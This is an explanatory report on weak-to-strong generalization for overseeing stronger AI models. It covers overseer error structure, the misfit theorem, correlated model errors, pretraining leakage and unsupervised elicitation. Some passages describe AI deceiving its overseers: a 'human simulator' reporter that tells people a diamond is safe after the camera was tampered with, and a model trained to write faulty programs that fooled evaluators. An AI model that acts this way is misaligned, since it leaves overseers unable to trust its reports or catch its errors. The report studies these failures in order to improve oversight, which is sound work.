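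In a follow-up on a different problem, Anthropic had more success at production scale. Its agents searched for ways to train out ten faults, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, they closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, while the released model closed 72 percent.

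These agents ran more than 50 experiments on the large model itself, guided by test scores, rather than supplying weak labels. Their findings therefore didn't have to carry over from a small model to Opus 4.8. The best methods also improved results on tests that Anthropic had withheld from the agents, a better safeguard than the first study had. The follow-up provides evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one when someone can already measure the fault.

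## Error structure and imitability

Two overseers with the same accuracy can produce very different students, so a small model that is right about as often as a person may still be a poor stand-in for that person. How the student turns out also depends on which questions the overseer gets wrong and in what pattern (its error structure), and on how easily the student can learn to reproduce those mistakes (their imitability).

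### Two overseers who are 70 percent right

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right. A strong student trains on these labels and then answers new questions of the same kind. Assume the student can already work out the right answers and needs the labels only to learn what the task is.

If the 300 errors fall at random, the student can't predict from a question whether its label is wrong. It matches the most labels, 700, by answering correctly. The errors average out over similar questions. Among 11 questions that test the same point, wrong labels outnumber right ones about 8 percent of the time, and among 101 this almost never happens. With enough labels, the student should get nearly everything right.

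Now suppose 300 of the questions are long, and the overseer gets them all wrong and all the short ones right. The student can match every label by answering short questions correctly and long ones incorrectly. It will then be right on about 70 percent of new questions, just like its overseer, and more labels won't help because they all follow the same rule. If the strong ceiling is 100 percent, PGR is close to 1 with random errors and 0 with errors on long questions.

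Most overseers probably make both kinds of error. The table shows an idealised student that distinguishes long questions from short ones and, for each group, learns whichever rule matches more of the labels.

| Overseer's errors on 300 long questions | Overseer's errors on 700 short questions | Student's accuracy on new questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | 210 | 100% |
| 120 | 180 | 100% |
| 180 | 120 | 70% |
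| 300 | 0 | 70% |

The student's accuracy drops suddenly once the overseer is wrong on more than half of the long questions. When the overseer makes 180 errors on long questions and 120 on short ones, the student corrects all the short-question errors but also gets wrong the 120 long questions that the overseer had labelled correctly. PGR is 0, the same as if the student had copied the overseer, although the two make different mistakes.

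Real students won't switch this sharply, and they may not notice the pattern at all. But human overseers could easily be wrong more than half the time on some recognisable type of question. For example, if people approve every program whose flaw is too subtle for them to find, they are wrong about all of them. A student that can find these flaws could learn to approve those programs too.

### Errors made to order

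Burns and colleagues tested how much error structure matters by constructing supervisors with different kinds of mistakes. They designed their simplest experiment so that the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. A mid-sized model represented each question in a science dataset as a list of numbers. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, while the student was given the whole list and could ignore the rest. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000. The student hardly improved on the supervisors' accuracy, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right.

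The researchers then flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those supervisors'. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its training labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from one of the copyable supervisors. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

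This may explain why another of their ideas failed. They added random noise to ordinary weak labels to make the supervisor harder for the student to copy. The student did copy less closely, especially early in training, but its final accuracy did not improve. The noise presumably obscured the supervisor's mistakes without removing them.

Burns and colleagues next trained full language models on labels with six patterns of error, all equally accurate:

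- the small model's own mistakes;
- errors on random questions;
- errors on the longest questions;
- errors on the shortest questions;
- errors on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- errors on the questions where the strong ceiling model was most confident and right.

PGR and the course of training both varied widely between these patterns. When trained on the small model's own mistakes, the student often improved at first and then began to reproduce them. It began copying errors on the longest questions much sooner, while with random errors it often kept improving throughout. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that give good results, but that random noise is a poor model of human error. A high PGR from a supervisor that matches people only in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the PGR that people would get.

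In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying one word. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but its average advantage shrank from about 0.6 to 0.04. Human overseers will rarely make copying this easy, but the experiment shows that a method can lose almost all its benefit when imitation becomes easier, even though the overseer's accuracy stays the same.

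### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

A student's agreement with its supervisor gives some idea of how much it copies the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 70 percent of test questions, a student that is always right will agree with it 70 percent of the time. If the questions are yes/no and a student agrees with this supervisor on 80 percent of them, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, agreement after naive training was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly by making the student copy fewer mistakes.

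Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because larger students have more capacity to learn a supervisor's habits and naive training rewards them for doing so. The result is an example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse at what their training rewards. Earlier studies that trained one model on another's outputs had similarly found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions, even with ample capacity.

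The trend partly reflects the greater accuracy of larger students. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor must be right. To separate copying from ignorance, researchers would need to know how often the same student makes those mistakes when trained without weak labels. If the supervisor gets 300 test questions wrong, and the student repeats 150 of those mistakes when trained on its labels but 60 when trained on true answers, the weak labels account for only about 90.

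Imitation also depends on the amount of data. If a supervisor follows a fixed rule that the student can represent, naive training on unlimited labels should eventually produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments trained on a limited number of labels and made at most a few passes through them. A developer with many more human labels might see more imitation.

### The misfit theorem

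Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the disagreement that remains between them when the student fails to imitate the supervisor fully.

Let t be the true answers, w the supervisor's answers and s the trained student's answers, all expressed as numbers. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of answers over all questions. The theorem is

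d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w).

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Training finds the closest match to w in V, the set of all prediction rules that the student could learn. This requires unlimited data.
2. V is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if researchers train only the last, linear layer of a network.
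3. V contains t, so the student is able to represent the truth exactly.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's mistakes. The proof starts from s and takes a small step towards t. For any λ between 0 and 1, the rule s + λ(t − s) is a weighted average of s and t, so it belongs to V. Since s is already the closest member of V to w, the step cannot bring the student closer to w:

d(s + λ(t − s), w) ≥ d(s, w).

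Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a × b over all questions. Expanding the squares and cancelling d(s, w) gives

2λ⟨t − s, s − w⟩ + λ² d(s, t) ≥ 0.

Dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to 0 leaves ⟨t − s, s − w⟩ ≥ 0. Now expand the supervisor's error in the same way:

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2⟨t − s, s − w⟩.

The last term is never negative, so d(w, t) is at least d(s, t) + d(s, w), which is the theorem. Geometrically, s is the projection of w onto V, and the inequality is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

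In the earlier example, if "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as −1, each of the two overseers is off by 2 on 30 percent of questions, which gives a squared error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. When the errors are random, the labels average 0.4 where the true answer is yes and −0.4 where it is no, so the student's best fit is 0.4 times the true answer. The misfit is then 0.84 and the student's error is 0.36, which add up to the overseer's 1.2. The student's outputs are too small in magnitude but have the right sign, so all its yes/no answers are correct. When the overseer instead errs on every long question, the student can learn the overseer's rule exactly, so the misfit and the improvement are both zero.

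Burns and colleagues trained their classifiers with a different measure of error than the theorem uses, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments, but their results fit it. The student gained almost nothing from a supervisor it could copy perfectly and a lot from one whose errors were unpredictable.

In a second version of the theorem, Charikar and colleagues allow the student to represent the truth only approximately and to train on a limited number of labels. This adds error terms to the guarantee. Those that depend on the number of labels shrink slowly, and halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. Large language models also rarely meet the convexity condition when researchers train all their layers, although the gain closely matched the misfit in the paper's experiments.

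Misfit would be attractive for overseeing superhuman work because measuring it doesn't require knowing the true answers. But it indicates improvement only if the student can represent the truth. A student that lacks the relevant knowledge might disagree with its overseer because the student is wrong. Training a student to disagree would also break the first assumption, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to help.

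### The human simulator

Burns and colleagues suggested that future models may copy their overseers' mistakes more readily than today's student models do, because developers train language models to predict human writing, which contains human opinions and mistakes, but do not explicitly train them to predict a particular smaller model's answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the extreme form of this problem. In its example, an AI controls a building that protects a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label simple cases, where they understand everything that happened, and hope the reporter generalises to complicated ones.

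Training on these labels could produce either a translator, which puts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers in the simple cases, but when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way that people would miss, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

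If people never make mistakes in training, the translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, and it is unclear which one training would produce. Any predictable human mistake favours the simulator. If 300 of 1,000 labels contain predictable errors, the translator matches 700 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

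Some human errors seem easy to learn. Using only a rule based on two simple tests, Wen and colleagues trained a model whose faulty programs fooled evaluators.

Other evidence suggests that models do not automatically predict or reproduce human mistakes well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to predict how difficult real test-takers had found questions from the US medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was only 0.28. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, for example, while GPT-5 scored 0.34. Models also struggled to play a weaker student, because they kept correctly answering questions that such a student would get wrong.

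This is less reassuring than it looks, because the models made these predictions without any training on test-takers' results, whereas a student in a weak-to-strong experiment sees thousands of its overseer's labels. Li and colleagues note that earlier systems trained on past test results could predict difficulty effectively within specific subjects. Their own models also improved to an average of 0.35 when the researchers averaged each model's predictions across different student roles, so the models had some usable knowledge that a single prompt did not bring out. But predicting how many people will fail a question is easier than predicting which answer a particular overseer will give.

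Differences between people might make their errors harder to copy. If 50 people with different weaknesses each label part of a dataset, one person's habits affect only a small share of the labels and act more like random noise. Mistakes that most of them share would remain. Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. Five overseers who are each right 70 percent of the time reach the right majority verdict about 84 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 percent of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

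### How much models' mistakes overlap

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models tested on questions that usually had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company overlapped more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues did not test people on these questions, and people may also favour the same tempting wrong option, so the figures do not establish that models' mistakes are more alike than people's.

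Forecasting allows a rough comparison of how strongly errors correlate among models and among humans. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from different companies 568 yes/no questions about future events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from other research. Part of the 0.77 is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same questions.

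Because of this overlap, repeating a result with a second small model from another company may do little to confirm it. The overlap also matters when the supervisor and student are both language models, because neither can correct a mistake they both make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this effect in weak-to-strong training. They started from a statistic called error consistency:

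k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two overseers agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 70 percent accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of questions by chance. k is 0.5 if they actually agree on 79 percent, and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

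Goel and colleagues then trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they had less in common with their supervisors before training (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, and it fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. They acknowledge that they did not establish cause and effect, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

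Students also learned new things from their supervisors. They were right on 42.2 percent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, so the ceiling isn't a true limit. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2 percent, the trained students 82.5 percent and the strong ceiling models 86.3 percent, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. A model that knew everything the supervisor and ceiling model knew would have scored 89.2 percent, and PGR measured against that score would be only 0.33.

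People probably have less in common with a large model than a small model does. If so, they may offer more knowledge that the student lacks, and proxy experiments would underestimate the benefit of human labels. The imitation worry points the other way, and either effect could be larger. Goel and colleagues found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the overlap between supervisor and student may grow in future experiments.

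### Comparing people's mistakes with models' mistakes

People and models often find different questions hard. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 315 candidate questions intended to be easy for people and gave each one to four people. They also tested 18 recent models on the 136 questions they kept. People were right on 84 percent of visual questions and 76 percent of questions about mathematics and following procedures, while the models were right on 83 and 98 percent. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had particular trouble counting objects in pictures.

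Question selection could explain some of this reversal. Each candidate question had to make at least one model fail. In a category that models have nearly mastered, such a question may need to be unusually tricky, so people could get it wrong too. The human and model scores also came from different sets of questions. But within the final set, human performance was a poor predictor of which questions the models would get wrong. The models correctly answered 89 percent of the questions that all four people solved and 93 percent of those that only three solved.

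*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found a weak positive relationship between human and model success rates on a different test. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that changes one grid into the other. Across 400 puzzles, human success rates correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model setting tested, and the settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four settings were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which partly explains the higher figures.

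The same study found that people and models often make similar mistakes. LeGris and colleagues used a language model to search for short programs that reproduced wrong answers, and found one for about half of the human errors and about half of the model errors. These programs tended to be simpler than the correct rule. The most common mistake was relying on the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost shape red when the rule was to colour the rarest one. A statistical classifier given these programs could not reliably tell human errors from those of models that were more accurate than people.

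A mistake is not predictable just because a short program can reproduce it. Many simple but wrong rules can fit part of a puzzle, and a student would still have to learn which one an overseer is likely to adopt. The other half of the errors had no such program, so LeGris and colleagues provide only limited evidence about how easily human mistakes can be imitated.

People seem to make some mistakes consistently. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday situations. One question described soup on a table and a person turning on the stove, then asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder. When the researchers later asked people in a second group the questions they had gotten wrong again, they tended to repeat their mistakes. Random flips would not repeat this consistently, so a student should be able to learn at least part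 of the pattern.

Studdiford and Lupyan's results also show why accuracy is a poor way to choose a proxy. People were right 71 percent of the time. The model whose answers matched theirs best was right only 61 percent of the time, although a larger model from the same family was about as accurate as people. Across 22 groups of questions, the best-matching model's performance correlated at 0.89 with people's, which somewhat overstates the match because the model was the best of 46. The most accurate models matched people less well. A researcher using these questions would have to choose between a proxy with human-like accuracy and one with more human-like mistakes.

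Researchers can also get information about a proxy's mistakes that they can't get about a person's. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels is correct, then trains the student only on the labels predicted most likely to be correct. Researchers cannot read a human overseer's internal activity like this. They might use the overseer's stated confidence or decision time instead, but the method's success with a weak model is no evidence that these substitutes would work.

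### Measuring imitability

None of these comparisons trained a strong model on people's oversight errors to see how easily it learns them. Most tested people and models on answering questions, whereas an overseer often judges an answer someone else wrote. People may be good at solving a type of problem and still approve a persuasive wrong solution to it.

How closely a model's errors match a person's is also a separate matter from how easily the model can learn to imitate that person. Suppose a person gets every long question wrong and a strong model gets them all right. They share no mistakes before training, yet the model could learn the person's pattern very quickly. Another person might make many of the same mistakes as the model, but for reasons that are hard to predict, which could make them harder to imitate. The negative correlation in the study by Kelly and colleagues is therefore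 weak evidence about whether strong models will learn to imitate people.

Researchers could measure imitability by extending the matched-label test, which compares students trained on equally accurate labels from people and from a small model. They would add a third set of labels, the true ones with some flipped at random. They would also collect human verdicts on the test questions and train students of several sizes on each set. For each student, they would count how often it repeats its overseer's mistakes on those questions, then subtract how often the same model makes those mistakes when trained on true answers.

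If larger students copied fewer mistakes from humans as well as from small models, the inverse scaling that Burns and colleagues found would extend to people, at least for current models. If they copied more human mistakes, that would be good reason to think small-model experiments overestimate how much students improve on human overseers. The test should include labels from single overseers and from large groups, since larger students might copy more mistakes only when they can learn one person's habits.

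## Salience and pretraining leakage

A student can outperform its supervisor only if it finds the right concept behind imperfect labels. This is easier when the concept is salient, meaning easy to extract from the student's own representations. Burns and colleagues warned that the concepts in their experiments may have been unusually salient because their strong models had learned from human writing that contained the answers. They call this pretraining leakage. The training text very probably included questions similar to the simple science questions in one of their datasets. For chess, it included games by players rated 1800 or higher, though the moves they played were not always the best ones.

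A superhuman system may learn much of what it knows through methods such as trial and reward or predicting missing parts of raw data, and it may never read a person's answer to the questions that matter most. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit than answers the system has read.

Leakage includes more than memorising test questions. If a model's pretraining data contains thousands of people correcting one another's arithmetic, it contains examples of people applying the idea of a correct solution, even if a particular problem never appears in it.

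### How easily the answers come out

Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on true answers with prompting on seven language tasks, using either an instruction alone or five solved examples as the prompt. Most models did poorly when prompted, but with five examples the largest models rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. When the weak supervisor labelled the five examples, prompting the largest students worked about as well as naive weak-to-strong training, or better, though training with the confidence loss usually beat prompting.

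Five examples can't teach a model much science, so the largest models must already have been able to do these tasks and needed little more than an indication of which task to do. Some of the high PGR on language tasks therefore probably reflects how little the supervisor had to convey. Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best when the task resembles the model's pretraining data. If so, leakage could change how the methods rank as well as how well they all score.

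Burns and colleagues also tried to make a concept more salient without using true answers. They trained the strong model on the chatbot conversations from their reward-modelling data, with people's preferences hidden, to predict the text of every response, including those ranked worst. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the strong ceiling model received the same extra training. But people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the extra training may have introduced leakage of its own. Using only responses from weaker models would have avoided this.

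Another experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and leave the model unchanged. If a probe classifies a concept well, that concept is fairly easy to read from the model's representations.

| Training of the strong model | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Probe on true answers, model unchanged | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on true answers | 78% |
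| Fine-tuning on true answers | 82% |

Training on flawed labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78 percent, closing six of the ten points between the probe and full fine-tuning, so it made the truth easier to read out. The probe was also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers after naive training, which means that the student's internal activity contained correct information that its answers did not use. Overseers of superhuman work could not directly fit a probe this way, because fitting it required true answers.

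### Gains appear only after enough pretraining

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the gains depend on what the student learned beforehand. The students were copies of two open models saved at successive stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each learned to choose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses, with a model of about one billion parameters as its supervisor. Roughly the first 15 Pythia copies failed to beat their supervisor. Later copies did, and their scores eventually levelled off.

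Yao and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which salience has an exact meaning. The right answer to an input x is

y = f(v\* · x),

where the direction v\* stands for the wanted concept. The data vary most along another direction, v, which pretraining discovers. Both directions have length 1, and their overlap is

ρ = |v · v\*|.

An overlap of 1 means the most prominent pattern in the data is the wanted concept, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The student starts from the direction that pretraining found. If that direction is close enough to v\*, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it. A student that starts in a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d in d dimensions, and in this model it fails even with true labels. In simulations, students that started with an overlap of 0.1 never beat the supervisor,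 while those that started at 0.7 or more soon did.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a related result for small two-layer networks, showing that weak supervision on one task can bring out the features the student needs for it while preserving the student's other abilities. Both proofs assume that pretraining has already provided the relevant structure, which may be missing when superhuman knowledge is latent in a less convenient form.

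The experiment with saved copies can't separate understanding from leakage either. A model that has pretrained for longer has a better general grasp of language and has also read more human opinions about what is helpful or harmful. Either could explain why later students did better.

### AlexNet supervises DINO

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment designed to avoid leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. The researchers trained a linear probe on each DINO model with those labels and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

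| Student | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The DINO models were pretrained without the answers, yet both students beat AlexNet. Weak-to-strong gains therefore do not require leakage of human answers. The stronger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its larger gap.

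Human choices still shaped what the students learned. DINO was trained on photographs from ImageNet, which people had collected to illustrate the dataset's categories. Photographs of the same kind of object also tend to look alike, so a system that learns to group similar images may come close to the human categories on its own. A hidden flaw in a program might not stand out in the same way.

People can also check these labels easily, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge beyond human reach. Burns and colleagues didn't compare DINO with an otherwise identical student that had seen human labels, which would have shown how much leakage adds. Researchers could make that comparison in chess by using the same supervisor for two equally strong students, one that learned from human games and one that learned only from self-play.

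### Training on the model's own labels

If a concept is salient enough, a model may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model. It gives each possible set a score:

U = αP − I

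P measures how well the model can predict each label from the other labelled examples. It is the sum of each label's log probability given those other examples. The term I counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without it, the method could score well by giving every example the same label. The weight α balances P and I.

Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Given that the first is true, the model can predict that the second is too, because both fit its concept of harmlessness. The search starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

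Llama models trained on their own ICM labels scored 77.0 percent at checking school mathematics, compared with 78.1 percent when trained on true labels. On a test of common misconceptions, they scored 90.9 percent with ICM labels and 92.0 percent with true labels. On preferences between chatbot responses, they scored 68.0 percent with ICM labels and 65.5 percent with crowdsourced human labels.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A few labels from that person might have revealed the rule. Supervision is therefore most valuable when the desired concept is easy to learn but the model would not default to it.

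The researchers also had a model decide which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which models are much better than people. Five annotators were right about 60 percent of the time. The model scored about 80 percent after training on either its own labels or the true ones. Prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. On this task, the model had useful knowledge that its human overseers lacked, and the researchers could elicit it without the overseers' labels.

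This ability probably still came from human writing. The model was trained on many texts by men and women, often with the author's name attached, and can detect patterns that annotators miss. The blog task therefore distinguishes superhuman judgment from human labels, but not from leakage in the broad sense.

Wen and colleagues argue that memorised test data is not a serious concern. Before training, the prompted models scored close to chance on most of the benchmarks, and the data for a later experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 was not in its pretraining data. This is evidence against memorised answers, but the models may still have learned the concepts in pretraining, because people have written a great deal about correct arithmetic, common misconceptions and helpful replies.

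Human labels also helped in the experiment with Claude. Most reward models were close to chance on two difficult test sets, but one trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels was right 66 percent of the time. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, knowledge from the supervisor mattered at least as much as elicitation when students fitted their training data.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

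Standard benchmarks may make these methods look better than they are, since truth is often the most obvious difference between the benchmarks' examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that remove this advantage and two others. They tested methods that use no labels and "easy-to-hard" methods that use labels only from a much easier task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Every method had to get a verdict from a Llama 3.1 model without letting it reason first.

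Some methods used prompting, such as bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's guesses in one round become its examples in the next. Others used probes. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's activity along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. Another probing method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the difference in activity between the two varies most.

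Canavan and colleagues had a model choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a more salient one, a mention in the prompt that a professor agreed with one answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

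The methods failed worse on a dataset of political statements. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

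*Unbalanced examples.* If an AI system rarely does anything harmful, nearly all the available examples will be safe. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands that were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe, then tested how well they distinguished safe sequences from ones that installed malware. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 99 or 100 percent safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It never used those examples, and it reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

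On school mathematics, imbalance clearly hurt CCS and PCA when all the training solutions were right, but they did about as well or better when all the solutions were wrong. Burns and colleagues had also seen confidence losses fail on highly unbalanced data, so imbalance can also hurt methods that use a supervisor.

*No definite answer.* The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions middling ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

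C = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on mathematics and X is an equal mixture of those and the scores on opinions. C is close to 1 if only the mathematics scores spread out, and 0.5 if the two sets look the same. Every method scored below 0.6, even though some ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC over 0.8. Their confidence was almost no help in telling which questions had an answer.

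Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent did not. In the other, they added labels from an easy task to help rule out irrelevant concepts. Combining PCA probes prevented the failure on political statements, and both remedies sometimes outperformed the existing methods. But neither was reliable or exceeded 0.75 on the unbalanced commands.

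The tests were lenient in that the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of a probe's direction meant "true", which an unsupervised probe does not identify. The tests were also strict, because they used older models that could not reason before answering. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the size of these failures does not carry over directly to a student with a supervisor.

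Even poor labels from an overseer can help a student model choose between two salient concepts, as long as the overseer's errors do not follow the wrong concept. Suppose the student can easily tell both whether a political statement is true and whether it is left-wing, and that these two concepts give the same label to 500 of 1,000 statements. An overseer who is right 65 percent of the time regardless of politics will match the truth on 650 statements and the political label on 500. Now suppose the overseer is partisan, and is right on 450 of the statements where the two labels agree but on only 200 of the others. The overseer still gets 650 right, but now matches the political label on 750, so training on these labels favors the political concept.

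### Measuring salience without true answers

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation because it was more salient to the model. But they inferred that it was more salient from the damage it did. To predict such a failure, researchers need a measure of salience that does not depend on the result.

One candidate is probe accuracy, which explained about 90 percent of the variation in students' scores for Pythia models judging harmlessness in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, and predicted success better than pretraining loss did. Part of this agreement comes from the setup, because the students, like the probe, were linear classifiers on an unchanged model, and differed mainly in being trained on weak labels instead of true ones. Computing probe accuracy also requires true answers, so it doesn't help where people can't check the work.

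Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a measure of how much the strong model represents that the weak model does not. It compares the main patterns in the two models' representations and needs no labels. Their theory implies that the strong model reproduces the weak model's errors when those errors fall within this difference, so a smaller difference should mean better results. The measure correlated strongly with the strong model's performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

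Applying it to people would be difficult, because researchers can't read a person's representations the way they can read a small model's. They could use a model that imitates the person's judgments instead, but they would then have to show that the model represents the questions the way the person does.

Burns and colleagues listed other signs of the right concept that researchers might detect without knowing the true answers. For example, the concept should be consistent across related questions, and the model should need little change to express it. These signs can show that a student has found *some* natural concept, but political leaning or the beliefs of a typical person could pass the same tests. Researchers need at least one piece of outside information to identify which concept is the truth.

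Answers to easy questions could provide it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. The best type of probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions. The models therefore still represented the correct answer even when they didn't give it.

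Two unsupervised probes, one of them CCS, each recovered 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions. They recovered only 15 and 36 percent when trained on all the questions, perhaps because the extra unlabelled data introduced other patterns to find. The result favours a small set of questions with trusted answers over a large unlabelled set. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the models on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find.

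Researchers could measure how salient the truth is to a model, relative to common human beliefs, on tasks they can check. They would label the same examples once with the true answers and once with what people tend to believe, then compare how readily the model learns each set of labels from a few examples. If the advantage of the true labels shrinks as models grow, weak-to-strong results from today's models are probably too optimistic. Applying this result to questions that nobody can check would still be extrapolation.

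### Which way the bias runs

Leakage most likely makes proxy experiments too optimistic. It gives the student a head start on the concept it is meant to learn, and superhuman systems may not have one. It may also favour methods that rely on the strong model's initial judgments, which could be one reason Anthropic's method did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4.

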